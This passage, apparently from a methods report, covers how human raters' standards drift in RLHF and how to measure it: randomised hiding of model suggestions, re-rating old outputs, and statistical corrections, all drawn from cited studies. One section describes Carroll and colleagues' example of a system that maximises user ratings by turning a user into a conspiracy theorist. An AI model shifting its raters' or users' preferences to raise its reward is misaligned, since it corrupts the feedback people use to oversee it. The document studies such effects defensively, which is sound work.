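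A taste shift of t points for version 2 remains, because only one side of the comparison receives it:

(r(version 2) + t) − r(version 1) = r(version 2) − r(version 1) + t

In the invented example, let 10 points equal one unit in the Bradley–Terry formula. Unexposed raters would then choose version 2 over version 1 in 67 of 100 comparisons. Adding 5 points of leniency to both versions leaves the figure at 67, but adding 3 points of taste for version 2 raises it to 73. The suggestion effect would raise it to 80 if the suggestions favoured only version 2. The gain in true quality alone would produce a figure of 60. Persuasive errors account for the other 7 comparisons among unexposed raters, so pairwise comparison does not remove their effect either.

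The Chatbot Arena votes show this difference between absolute and relative judgements. Voters can pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, against an average of 17.1% over the period. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues found a significant increase in "both are bad" votes for 17 of 18 frequently judged models, as one would expect if voters had become harsher on all of them.

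Harsher voters can also hide progress. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Voters had become harsher by roughly enough to hide the models' improvement.

These votes are good evidence that standards can change while rankings stay the same. They are weaker evidence about performative feedback drift, because Chen and colleagues attribute the change to progress across many companies' models, and nobody retrained the models in question during the study.

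Examiners also use paired comparisons to cancel out differences in judges' severity. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a study in which 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays in pairs, producing a ranking with a reliability of 0.97. Whitehouse and Pollitt explain that a judge's severity doesn't matter as long as the judges share criteria. Their statistical method can flag a judge whose choices don't fit the common ranking, but it would miss a change in taste shared by all the judges, because they would still agree with one another.

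### What true quality means when nothing is verifiable

True quality has an obvious meaning for questions such as the correct dose of a drug, but there is no correct answer to look up for whether an answer should sound excited or neutral. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that what a rating should track depends on the raters' role. Raters may serve as extensions of the designers and judge as the designers would. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, in which case their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

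The table takes its questions and roles from Coyne, and applies them to a change in raters' standards.

| Question | Role of the raters | True quality | When a changed standard is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose right? | Evidence about a fact | Agreement with the fact | If raters become less accurate |
| Is it offensive to reproduce this lyric? | Evidence about a community | Agreement with the community's view | If the community has not changed in the same way |
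| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers | Agreement with the designers | If the designers would reject the change |
| Should the model take a stance on a political dispute? | Authority | What the raters legitimately decide | Not simply because it has changed |

Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT as an example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when they selected raters, they counted it against anyone who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under this role, a developer can measure drift by checking raters against the designers' own labels. But designers also work with the model and may come to like its habits, as the raters do. Labels they wrote before seeing the new version would be a safer reference.

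When raters stand in for a community, someone who judges one model's answers for a living may stop resembling the public, so an unexposed rater seems the better choice. That advantage seems to shrink as more of the public uses language models. Once most people use them, someone who never has is unusual, and the experienced rater's taste may be closer to the community's.

If the raters have authority over a matter such as layout, their new liking for bullet points would be a reason to use them, and the developer could not dismiss the 3 points of taste in the example as an error. Version 2 would then have gained 7 points that count, 4 for correct answers and 3 for layout. The 3 points of persuasive error would still not count, since authority over layout does not make a false statement true. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities, which would help to distinguish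 the points for layout from those for persuasive error.

Few rating programmes are likely to have this authority. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any. A group may acquire authority if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. A pool that a contractor selected for speed or for agreement with the developer does not meet those conditions.

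Even a group with authority may change its standard for good or bad reasons. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people graded a language model's outputs, and five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, which looks like learning. But the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model produced. Two of them at first rejected any list of extracted names that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. We can't tell from their grades whether they realised the rule was too strict or lowered it to a level the model could reach.

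Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences should count when an AI system has changed them. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100, but once the system has shown it to him, he wants more and rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the ratings he gives at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist over any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no behaviour is best by both his old and his new preferences.

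"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives for an AI system whose users' preferences can change. Each objective either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action under it was to do nothing. The paper also finds that the same mathematics can describe a different situation in which the influence seems welcome, so the formal structure may not be enough to determine whether a change is legitimate.

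Coyne argues that a developer who trains raters to agree with its own views destroys the independence that gives them authority. The same reasoning seems to apply if the developer's model changes their standards, even if nobody intended it, because their approval then partly reflects the developer's own product. A developer could describe the old and new standards to the raters and ask which they want to keep, but their current tastes would influence their answer.

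## Randomising which raters see the model's suggestions

The suggestion effect is the easiest part of a rise in ratings to measure, because a developer can switch the suggestions off. These may be proposed scores, labels or verdicts on which of two answers is better. If the developer randomly chooses which raters see them, any difference between the two groups' ratings that is too large to be chance comes from the suggestions.

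### How the procedure works

The developer first fixes the instructions and the set of outputs, so that raters who see the suggestions and raters who don't judge the same things. The model produces a suggestion for every output, whether or not anyone will see it. Before a rater opens an output, a random draw determines whether they will see the suggestion. The system records the suggestion, the model version, the result of the draw and the rating.

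Suggestions that nobody saw are worth storing too. Raters who don't see a competent model's suggestions will still agree with many of them, and the developer needs their rate of agreement to know how much showing the suggestions adds.

To find the suggestion effect, the developer subtracts the average rating without suggestions from the average rating with them. If the same outputs get 66 points from raters who see suggestions and 60 from raters who don't, the effect is 6 points. When the developer later compares two versions of the model, they should use only the ratings made without suggestions.

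Ratings from raters who never see the model's suggestions can still drift, because those raters still read the model's answers. In the earlier example, hiding the suggestions reduced the 19-point rise by only 4 points.

### Assignment by item or by rater

A team can randomise each output separately, so that every rater sees suggestions on about half of their work, or randomise each rater once, so that the rater sees suggestions either always or never.

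Assignment by item gives more precise results, because each rater serves as their own comparison and differences in severity cancel. Suppose that 100 raters judge 40 outputs each. Their severity varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their individual ratings vary by a further 15. If suggestions affect everyone equally, the standard errors of the estimated effect are:

- by rater: √(2 × (10² + 15²/40) / 50) = 2.1 points
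- by item: √(2 × (15²/20) / 100) = 0.5 points

Randomising by rater would need about 19 times as many people to be as precise. A remedy that needs fewer people is to have everyone rate the first 20 outputs without suggestions, then compare how much each group changes on the other 20. This lowers the standard error to 0.9 points.

The weakness of assignment by item is carryover, where a suggestion on one output affects the rating of the next. A rater who has just seen the model suggest 80 points for each of ten chatty answers may give the eleventh 80 points even with no suggestion shown. The unassisted ratings then contain some of the model's influence, so the comparison underestimates the effect of the suggestions.

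The same problem arose in a study of software developers. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could use AI tools on (METR, 2026). Recht (2025) argued in *Are developers finally out of a job* that the usual analysis assumes a task's result depends only on its own assignment, and that this assumption fails in METR's study. For example, someone who let an AI write one part of a program might need longer to write the next part alone, because they know the code less well.

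A group that never sees suggestions reveals carryover. In this invented example, one group sees suggestions on a random half of its outputs and the other on none:

| Group | Average rating, suggestion shown | Average rating, suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sees suggestions on half of the outputs | 66 | 63 |
| Never sees suggestions | – | 60 |

Within the first group, the effect appears to be 3 points. But even when the suggestion is hidden, these raters score outputs 3 points higher than the second group does, so the full effect is 6. If the developer had used the first group's unassisted ratings to evaluate the model, half of the model's influence would have remained in the evaluation. A developer who can run only one design should therefore assign by rater if the ratings will be used for evaluation, and accept the larger error.

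### Agreement with the model among crowdworkers and experts

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had each annotator work in only one condition. The 410 annotators made over 7,000 annotations. Most of them worked on 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community resources during the COVID-19 pandemic, and chose from 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition.

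The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the interface. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five annotators had to agree before a label counted.

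| Annotators required | No suggestions | With suggestions, range over the three formats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Agreement at least doubled at every threshold. Telling annotators that the labels came from AI gave them no real protection, since all three formats produced at least 81% overlap under the three-of-five rule. Highlighting the labels in advance produced unanimous agreement most often.

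Schroeder and colleagues then did what a careless developer might do, and used the annotators' labels as the answer key for GPT-4. They scored it with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

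Suppose GPT-4 gives a label to 20 excerpts. Annotators working without its suggestions give the label to 14 excerpts, including 8 of GPT-4's 20. GPT-4's precision is 8/20 = 0.40, its recall is 8/14 = 0.57, and its F1 is 0.47. When annotators see the suggestions, they give the label to 23 excerpts, including 17 of GPT-4's 20. Precision rises to 0.85, recall to 0.74 and F1 to 0.79, although GPT-4's labels have not changed.

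These invented counts reproduce the real averages. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had read its suggestions. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The change varied widely between labels. GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score for discussion of the post-pandemic future stayed at 0.81. Annotators without suggestions applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19, enough to change what a health department would conclude about why people get vaccinated.

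A developer relying on the usual signs of quality would have missed the problem. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed comprehension checks about as often as the control group, so they had not stopped paying attention. Agreement between annotators also rises when they all see the same suggestions, which makes the labels look more reliable. A second language model would not have been a safe check either. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but 0.44 against labels from unassisted people.

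Annotators also took longer per item with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

These annotators were crowdworkers doing an ambiguous task, and experts might be more independent. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested four specialists in international policy, who assigned topics to the paragraphs of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist worked on one interview alone and on another with GPT-4's topics already marked. The researchers measured agreement with GPT-4 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so 0% means no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement.

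| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, working alone | Kappa with GPT-4, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50.2% | 68.9% |
| A2 | 36.6% | 70.7% |
| A3 | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| A4 | 29.0% | 84.4% |
| Average | 43.9% | 71.5% |

Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts sped up, from 96 to 225 words per minute. Agreement rose for all four, but the increases ranged from 3 to 55 points, so the average is weak evidence of how another expert would respond. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but their test treats about 176 paragraphs in each setting as separate observations, although only four people labelled them.

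Carryover may also have affected the comparison. Two of the experts worked with suggestions first and alone second. The other two worked in the opposite order, but they had seen GPT-4's suggestions earlier, when the group drew up its list of topics, so every expert had worked with the model before labelling an interview alone. If they remembered what it tended to suggest, the 43.9% is too high and the suggestions had a larger effect than the 28-point difference. Checking this would have required experts who never saw suggestions.

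Both studies examined text annotation, where people label what someone else said. Preference raters instead judge the model's own answers, and neither study measured how much seeing a proposed score would change their ratings.

### Why agreement does not show error

Greater agreement shows that the suggestions influenced raters, but the raters may have been right to follow them. In an invented example, raters mark 100 answers as true or false, and 70 of their marks are correct when they work alone. When they see the model's suggestions, they adopt its mark on 60% of the answers where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

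| | Good model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's marks that are correct | 90 | 60 |
| Agreement with the model, working alone | 70 | 70 |
| Agreement with the model, suggestions shown | 88 | 88 |
| Raters' correct marks, working alone | 70 | 70 |
| Raters' correct marks, suggestions shown | 82 | 64 |

The good model is right in 25 of the 30 disagreements, so raters who switch to its answer in 18 of them correct 15 mistakes and make 3 new ones. The poor model is right in only 10 of the 30, so raters who switch just as often correct 6 mistakes and make 12 new ones. Agreement is the same in both columns, and only the verified answers show which model helped.

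In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 checked 219 marketing messages for compliance, and its judgements were compared with human-verified labels. When each prompt included a deliberately wrong label, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49% (17 fewer correct judgements), and its agreement with the wrong label rose from 11.42% to 18.72% (16 more judgements). Human raters may react differently to wrong suggestions.

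In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had verified answers and human annotators, but no group without suggestions. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Their instructions attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had written the figures by hand to plant errors. Everyone saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong figure.

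Beck and colleagues distinguished undercorrection, which is accepting a wrong suggestion, from overcorrection, which is rejecting a right one. Annotators who had to type in the correct value after rejecting a figure rejected fewer figures than those who only had to click "incorrect", so they undercorrected more and overcorrected less. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no effect from a change that made people more willing to agree with the AI.

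Neither a bonus for the most accurate annotators nor a run of three wrong figures at the start made much difference, but attitudes to AI did. About half of the annotators had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, and those with a favourable view let more errors through than sceptics did. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a short chat made people think better of AI. If months of rating work have the same effect, raters could follow suggestions more readily over time, and a developer would have to measure the suggestion effect again with each version.

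Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not include a condition without suggestions, which limits what these results mean. Annotators caught 82% of misspelt or invented values, but only 31% of errors that violated the task's definitions. They may have missed the other 69% because they trusted the AI, or because they misunderstood the definitions and would have made the same mistakes alone. To separate these explanations, a study needs right and wrong suggestions, some shown and some hidden, on questions with verified answers.

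### What old records can reveal

A developer may have years of ratings from raters who always saw suggestions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when such records are enough to calculate a prediction's effect on the outcome. Its examples are credit scores and similar predictions about people, but the same algebra applies to a suggested score.

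The records are generally not enough if the prediction is deterministic, meaning the same features always produce the same prediction. Suppose x measures how clear an answer is, and the model always suggests the score ŷ = 2x. Raters give 2x for clarity and add half the suggested score, so their ratings are 2x + 0.5ŷ = 3x. The developer sees only that ratings equal 3x, which fits other explanations equally well. The table shows what three of them imply for a new version that suggests 4x for the same answer.

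| Explanation of the ratings | Ratings with the old version | Ratings with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 3x, suggestions have no effect | 3x | 3x |
| 2x + 0.5ŷ | 3x | 4x |
| x + ŷ | 3x | 5x |

More ratings of the same kind would not help, because clarity and the suggestion always change together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove this in general and describe three ways to overcome the problem.

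The first is randomness in the prediction. If the system sometimes adds 2 points to the suggestion at random, equally clear answers will have different suggestions. Ratings will be 1 point higher where the suggestion is 2 points higher, so the effect is 0.5 per point of suggestion. The proof covers only suggestions that the old system could have shown for that answer, so an experiment that shows or hides version 1's suggestions can't establish for certain the effect of version 2's suggestions where they differ.

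Overparameterisation, here meaning that the model's predictions follow a more complex pattern than people's own judgements, can also help. Suppose the model suggests 2x + x², while raters still give 2x for clarity and add half of the suggestion. Their ratings become 3x + 0.5x². If the developer knows that people's own response to clarity is a straight line, the x² must come from the suggestion, and its coefficient again gives the suggestion's weight, 0.5. But nobody knows that raters' own response is a straight line. They might like clarity up to a point and then find an answer patronising, which would add a curve to their own judgements.

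The third possibility is a discrete prediction, such as a whole number of stars. A model that rounds its scores will suggest 3 stars for an answer it scores at 3.49 and 4 stars for one it scores at 3.51. The answers are nearly identical, so if raters give them 3.4 and 3.7 stars on average, the extra suggested star raises the rating by about 0.3. This estimate applies near the rounding point. To extend it to other answers, the developer has to assume that the suggestion and the answer's features contribute separately to the rating.

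Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the theory by adding simulated effects of prediction to census data. When the old predictions were deterministic and simple, using them as an input made forecasts for a new model worse than leaving them out. When the old predictions included even a little noise, were more complex or were rounded, using them made the forecasts about as accurate as those of a model trained directly on the new data. With 5,000 examples, errors grew as the new model's predictions moved away from the old ones, so the researchers recommend changing a model gradually.

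Two of the method's assumptions limit its use for language models. First, one person's prediction must not affect another person's outcome. For ratings, this means that a suggestion shown with one output must not affect the rating of another, and carryover between outputs breaks this rule. Second, the features must keep the same distribution, but a retrained language model writes different answers. Old records are therefore most useful for measuring the effect of suggestions within one model version, and only if the system stored the suggestions.

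### Alternating forced predictions

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes CheckerBoard, a method for detecting whether a model's predictions change which kinds of cases arrive later. It temporarily replaces the predictions with a fixed pattern and checks how the data change. For example, if a lender approves loans for one kind of applicant, more people of that kind may apply.

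CheckerBoard divides the range of one feature, such as income, into bands. It predicts "will repay" for everyone in one band and "will default" for everyone in the next, regardless of what the model would have predicted. After a set number of cases, 1,000 by default, it swaps the two predictions and keeps swapping them until the trial ends.

For each period, CheckerBoard compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and calculates how the shares of correctly and wrongly predicted cases have changed. A statistical test then compares the two sets of changes across all periods. If predictions have no influence, the sets should look alike. A recession might also change who applies for loans, but its effect would not reverse every time the pattern does, so the method can separate drift caused by the model from drift with other causes.

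In simulations in which only one of two classes responded to predictions, CheckerBoard detected strong drift in 96% of runs. It detected drift in 72% of runs when the drift was a hundredth as strong, and in 10% when it was a thousandth as strong, the same rate as with no drift. Across all the experiments, false alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs, despite a significance threshold of 1%. The method also worked well on real loan and water-quality data with simulated drift, but failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. Gower-Winter and colleagues could not find any real data with known model-caused drift to test it on.

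CheckerBoard works best before the deployed model has had much influence. Detection fell even when an ordinary classifier made only a quarter of the predictions, because the classifier soon brought the data to a stable state. By analogy, a developer who starts looking for drift after many rounds of retraining might find steady ratings, even though the model changed its raters long ago. A standard detector based on rising prediction errors failed in every simulation, since feedback can make a model's predictions more accurate.

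The method deliberately makes some predictions wrong. If two classes are equally common in every band, about half of the forced predictions are wrong. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that another method would be necessary where deliberate errors are unethical or impractical. A lender, for example, could hardly reject sound applicants to study them.

A developer could run a similar test on raters by suggesting high scores for bulleted answers one week and for plain prose the next, then checking whether the raters' later unassisted scores shifted the same way. This could show that suggestions change raters' taste, but it would also teach them a standard that the developer knows is arbitrary. The test would be safer with a separate panel whose ratings never reach the training data. Hiding suggestions reveals less about lasting changes but avoids misleading raters.

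### People who refuse to work without AI

Random assignment works only if people accept the result of the draw. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 software developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks for which the draw ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. More developers also declined to take part than in the first experiment.

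METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse, but it considers higher expectations of AI the main reason. AI probably saves the most time for the missing people and tasks, so the results likely understate its benefit. In the first experiment, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, they took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, and both confidence intervals included zero. METR calls the new data very weak evidence about how much AI now speeds developers up.

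Raters usually cannot choose what they rate, so they have less opportunity to hold back tasks. They can still refuse the job or leave it, and when they do so matters. In this invented example, the half of the raters who rely on suggestions give 64 points without them and 74 with them. The other half give 56 points without suggestions and 58 with them.

| What the reliant raters do | Average with suggestions | Average without | Measured effect |
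|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either assignment | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| Refuse to join the study | 58 | 56 | 2 |
| Join, but leave if they get no suggestions | 66 | 56 | 10 |

Refusal can make the effect look three times too small or considerably too large. If everyone rates some outputs without suggestions before the draw, the developer will know those who left had been scoring 64, and can correct the last row by assuming they would have kept scoring 64. But this does not correct for people who never joined. For its own research, METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and fixed tasks that participants do not choose. In a rating study, both groups would have to receive the higher pay, because otherwise pay would be another difference between them.

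Assigning suggestions by rater addresses carryover but may increase refusals. METR expects that assigning each software developer to use AI always or never would reduce selection bias in tasks but worsen it in participants. A rater who would tolerate losing suggestions on half of their outputs may not accept losing them for a month. Or they may stay and paste the answers into another chatbot, so that supposedly unassisted ratings reflect a different model's suggestions and the model developer's records do not show it.

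## Re-rating old outputs to measure drift

Hiding a model's suggestions does not undo a change in the raters' own standards. A developer can check for such a change by having current raters score anchor outputs from an earlier version and comparing the new scores with the original ones. Because the texts are the same, a different average suggests that the raters or their working conditions have changed. The method comes from educational testing, where researchers have also identified several ways it can give misleading results.

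### Trend scoring in educational testing

Testing agencies call this method trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the procedure. An agency collects written answers on occasion A, has people score them, and stores both the answers and the scores. When it sets the same questions again on occasion B, it has the new scorers also score some of the stored answers. It then compares the old and new scores for each of those answers.

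The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what pupils know, has current scorers rescore a pool of answers from an earlier assessment, according to its scoring documentation. In 2020, scorers rescored reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. A second scorer also scores 5% of the current year's answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how much scorers disagree when no time has passed.

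Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, measured the effect of skipping the rescoring. They used two forms of a licensing test for educators, each given twice. Multiple-choice questions made up 70% of the score and written answers the other 30%. For each form, the researchers mixed the written answers of just over 500 people from the first sitting with those from the second, so that the same scorers marked both sets in the same way.

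The new scorers gave the old answers less credit on one form, which lowered the average total score by 0.84 points out of 114, and more credit on the other, which raised it by 0.72 points out of 113. Liao and colleagues then tested several ways of equating the two sittings, which means converting scores from one to the scale of the other. The table gives the typical error in points, measured against an equating in which two new scorers had marked every old answer. The agency considers an error above 0.5 points large because it tends to change the score a candidate receives.

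| Method | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| No rescoring | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Comparison through multiple-choice questions only | 0.74–0.86 | 0.73–0.93 |
| One new scorer per old answer | 0.33–0.41 | 0.27–0.31 |

Without rescoring, the error was too large on both forms, even though people had marked less than a third of the test. Multiple-choice questions need no human judgement, but they could not replace rescoring because they measure somewhat different skills. One new scorer was nearly as good as two, which should encourage developers who cannot afford several ratings for each old output.

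The shifts also varied with the quality of the answer. On Form A, the new scorers were harsher mainly on average answers, while on Form B they were more lenient mainly on below-average ones. A developer who corrected every score by the same amount would have overcorrected some answers and undercorrected others. Liao and colleagues add that small shifts in the same direction can add up over several sittings to a substantial change in the standard for passing.

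### Applying the method to model versions

While version 1 is still current, the developer has to draw a random sample of prompts and outputs and store them with their ratings, the raters' identities, the instructions and the layout of the rating screen. When raters start on version 2, the developer mixes the old outputs into their queue without marking them. The developer uses any change in the old outputs' average score as an estimate of the leniency shift and subtracts it from version 2's score, as in the earlier 19-point example.

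Old outputs are harder to disguise than old exam answers because each version of a model has its own style. A rater who has spent months with version 2 may recognise version 1 from its stock opening phrase and mark it down for being obsolete. Morabito and colleagues found that a description alone can change people's ratings of a model, so a recognisable style might also change them.

The developer can easily remove version names and dates and display all outputs in the same font and layout. Editing the text is riskier, since the edited version may be better or worse than the one raters originally scored. If the developer wants to remove headings or stock phrases, it should make the edits and have raters score the edited copy while version 1 is current. It can also add outputs from other models to the queue, so that an unfamiliar style no longer suggests an old version. Afterwards, it can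 ask raters to guess which outputs were old. If half were old and raters guess right about 50% of the time, they can't tell old outputs from new ones.

Some outputs become worse with age. An answer that names the current prime minister may have been right when the developer stored it and wrong when raters see it again. Raters who mark it down are judging correctly, so the developer should choose prompts whose answers do not go out of date.

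The developer also has to choose who re-rates the outputs. The original raters may remember an output and repeat their old score. New raters avoid this problem, but then the developer can't tell whether a change in scores comes from individuals changing their standards or from a change in staff. Using both groups and comparing their scores would help.

With many versions, the developer must also decide how far back to go. It could re-rate version 1's outputs when version 2 arrives, version 2's when version 3 arrives, and so on, then add up the changes. If each comparison has an independent random error of 1 point, the sum of nine comparisons has an error of √9 = 3 points. Re-rating version 1's outputs alongside version 10's keeps the error at 1 point, but version 1's outputs will be the easiest to recognise.

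### How the choice of outputs can imitate drift

Storing version 1's best outputs, or the ones that drew complaints, produces false drift through regression to the mean. An output with an unusually high score is probably good, but it probably also had some luck, such as a generous rater. Its score will tend to fall on re-rating because the luck is unlikely to repeat, even though the output's quality hasn't changed.

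The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the ratings, which is the share of their variance that comes from lasting differences between outputs:

expected re-rating = average + reliability × (original rating − average)

If ratings have a reliability of 0.7, outputs chosen because they scored 10 points above average should score 7 above average when re-rated. The raters then appear to have become 3 points harsher, although they have not changed. The table assumes that all outputs averaged 60 points, and adds a case in which the raters really have become 3 points more lenient.

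| Outputs chosen for re-rating | Original rating | Re-rating, same standards | Re-rating, 3 points more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points above average | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| At random | 60 | 60 | 63 |
| 10 points below average | 50 | 53 | 56 |

If the developer re-rates only the best outputs, regression to the mean cancels the real drift and the ratings look stable. Re-rating only the worst outputs makes the drift look twice as large as it is. Actual ratings may be less reliable than 0.7. In the licensing test, two scorers' ratings of the same answer typically correlated at around 0.5 or higher. At a reliability of 0.5, the false drift in this example would be 5 points. Averaging four independent ratings per output would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and reduce the false drift to 2 points.

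The same problem affects samples that nobody chose specifically for high or low scores. Agencies often want an equal number of answers from each score level, because a random sample might contain hardly any answers with a rare score. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023), by researchers at ETS, a large American testing organisation, shows how much this matters. In its example, every answer is either good or bad, and the scoring stays the same while the mix of answers in the sample differs. On rescoring, 90% of the answers originally marked good are marked good again, and so are 40% of those originally marked bad.

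| Originally good | Good on rescoring | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (as in the full set) | 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | 87% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 75% | 81% | 0.525 |

A sample with too many good answers makes the scorers seem to have become harsher, and one with too few makes them seem more lenient. Exact agreement and kappa also move in opposite directions. McClellan and colleagues therefore advise against using kappa to evaluate rescoring. NCES, which runs the national assessment, sets minimum kappa values of 0.7 for items with two or three score points and 0.6 for longer scales. A sample with the wrong mix could therefore trigger a needless investigation.

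The odds ratio avoids the problem. It divides the odds of a good rescore among answers first marked good by the same odds among answers first marked bad. In all three rows it is (0.9/0.1) / (0.4/0.6) = 13.5. But it measures association rather than agreement, and McClellan and colleagues leave open how best to apply it to scales with more than two scores.

Significance tests can also be badly wrong. Donoghue and Sgammato give the example of scorers who assign a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, regardless of the original score. In a sample of 100 answers with 90 original 2s, the average falls by 0.4 points and the paired t-statistic is 6.83 (values above about 2 usually count as significant). With 80 original 1s, the average rises by 0.3 points and the result is again highly significant. An agency would conclude that its scorers had become stricter in the first case and more lenient in the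 second, even though they behaved the same way in both.

Reweighting corrects part of this. Suppose 90% of the sampled answers were originally rated good, compared with 80% of the full set. The developer multiplies the results for good answers by 0.8/0.9 and those for bad answers by 0.2/0.1. In the table above, this restores the first row, including its kappa of 0.50. However, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) warn in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that reweighting corrects only the expected value of a statistic. It does not guarantee that the usual significance test will work. Each bad answer counts double here, so a few lucky or unlucky scores among them affect the result more than an ordinary test allows for.

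### Comparing like with like

Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing the new scores with the second scores that other raters gave a similar sample on occasion A. The developer has to make this comparison separately for each original score. Among outputs that first received 4 stars, for instance, the developer compares the scores other raters gave at the time with the scores raters give now. Regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so it cancels out in the difference.

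To combine the results, the developer calculates

E = Σ wₖdₖ / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

Here dₖ is the average new score minus the average second score from occasion A, among outputs with original score k. The weight wₖ is the share of all occasion A outputs with that score, and sₖ is the standard error of dₖ. If the raters have not changed, E should lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

Suppose raters originally rated 80% of version 1's outputs good. When these outputs were rated a second time during the same period, 90% were rated good again, and 94% are rated good now. Among outputs originally rated bad, 40% were rated good the second time, and 50% are now. The overall drift is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points. If each of the four percentages comes from 100 outputs, E is about 1.5, so the drift could easily be chance. With 400 outputs each, E is about 3.1, so the developer can be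 fairly confident that the raters have become more lenient.

Donoghue and Sgammato tested the method in a simulation with 78,750 combinations of conditions, varying the size and mix of the sample, the difficulty of the question and the amount of drift. The ordinary paired t-test raised far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers from each score level. The comparison with second scores raised false alarms in about 2% of cases for every kind of sample, and detected drift in 79% on average.

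To use this method, a developer must collect second ratings while version 1 is current. Many rating programmes collect only one rating for most outputs, and a developer can't find out later what second ratings people would have given at the time. A developer without second ratings should re-rate a random sample, where upward and downward regression to the mean cancel out.

### Estimating severity with the many-facet Rasch model

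Re-rating gives the average change for a whole group of raters. If the group's membership changes, or some people rate far more outputs than others, a statistical model can separate the quality of the outputs from the severity of each rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use the same many-facet Rasch model as Sachdeva and Boudol, but let each rater use the scale differently:

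log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

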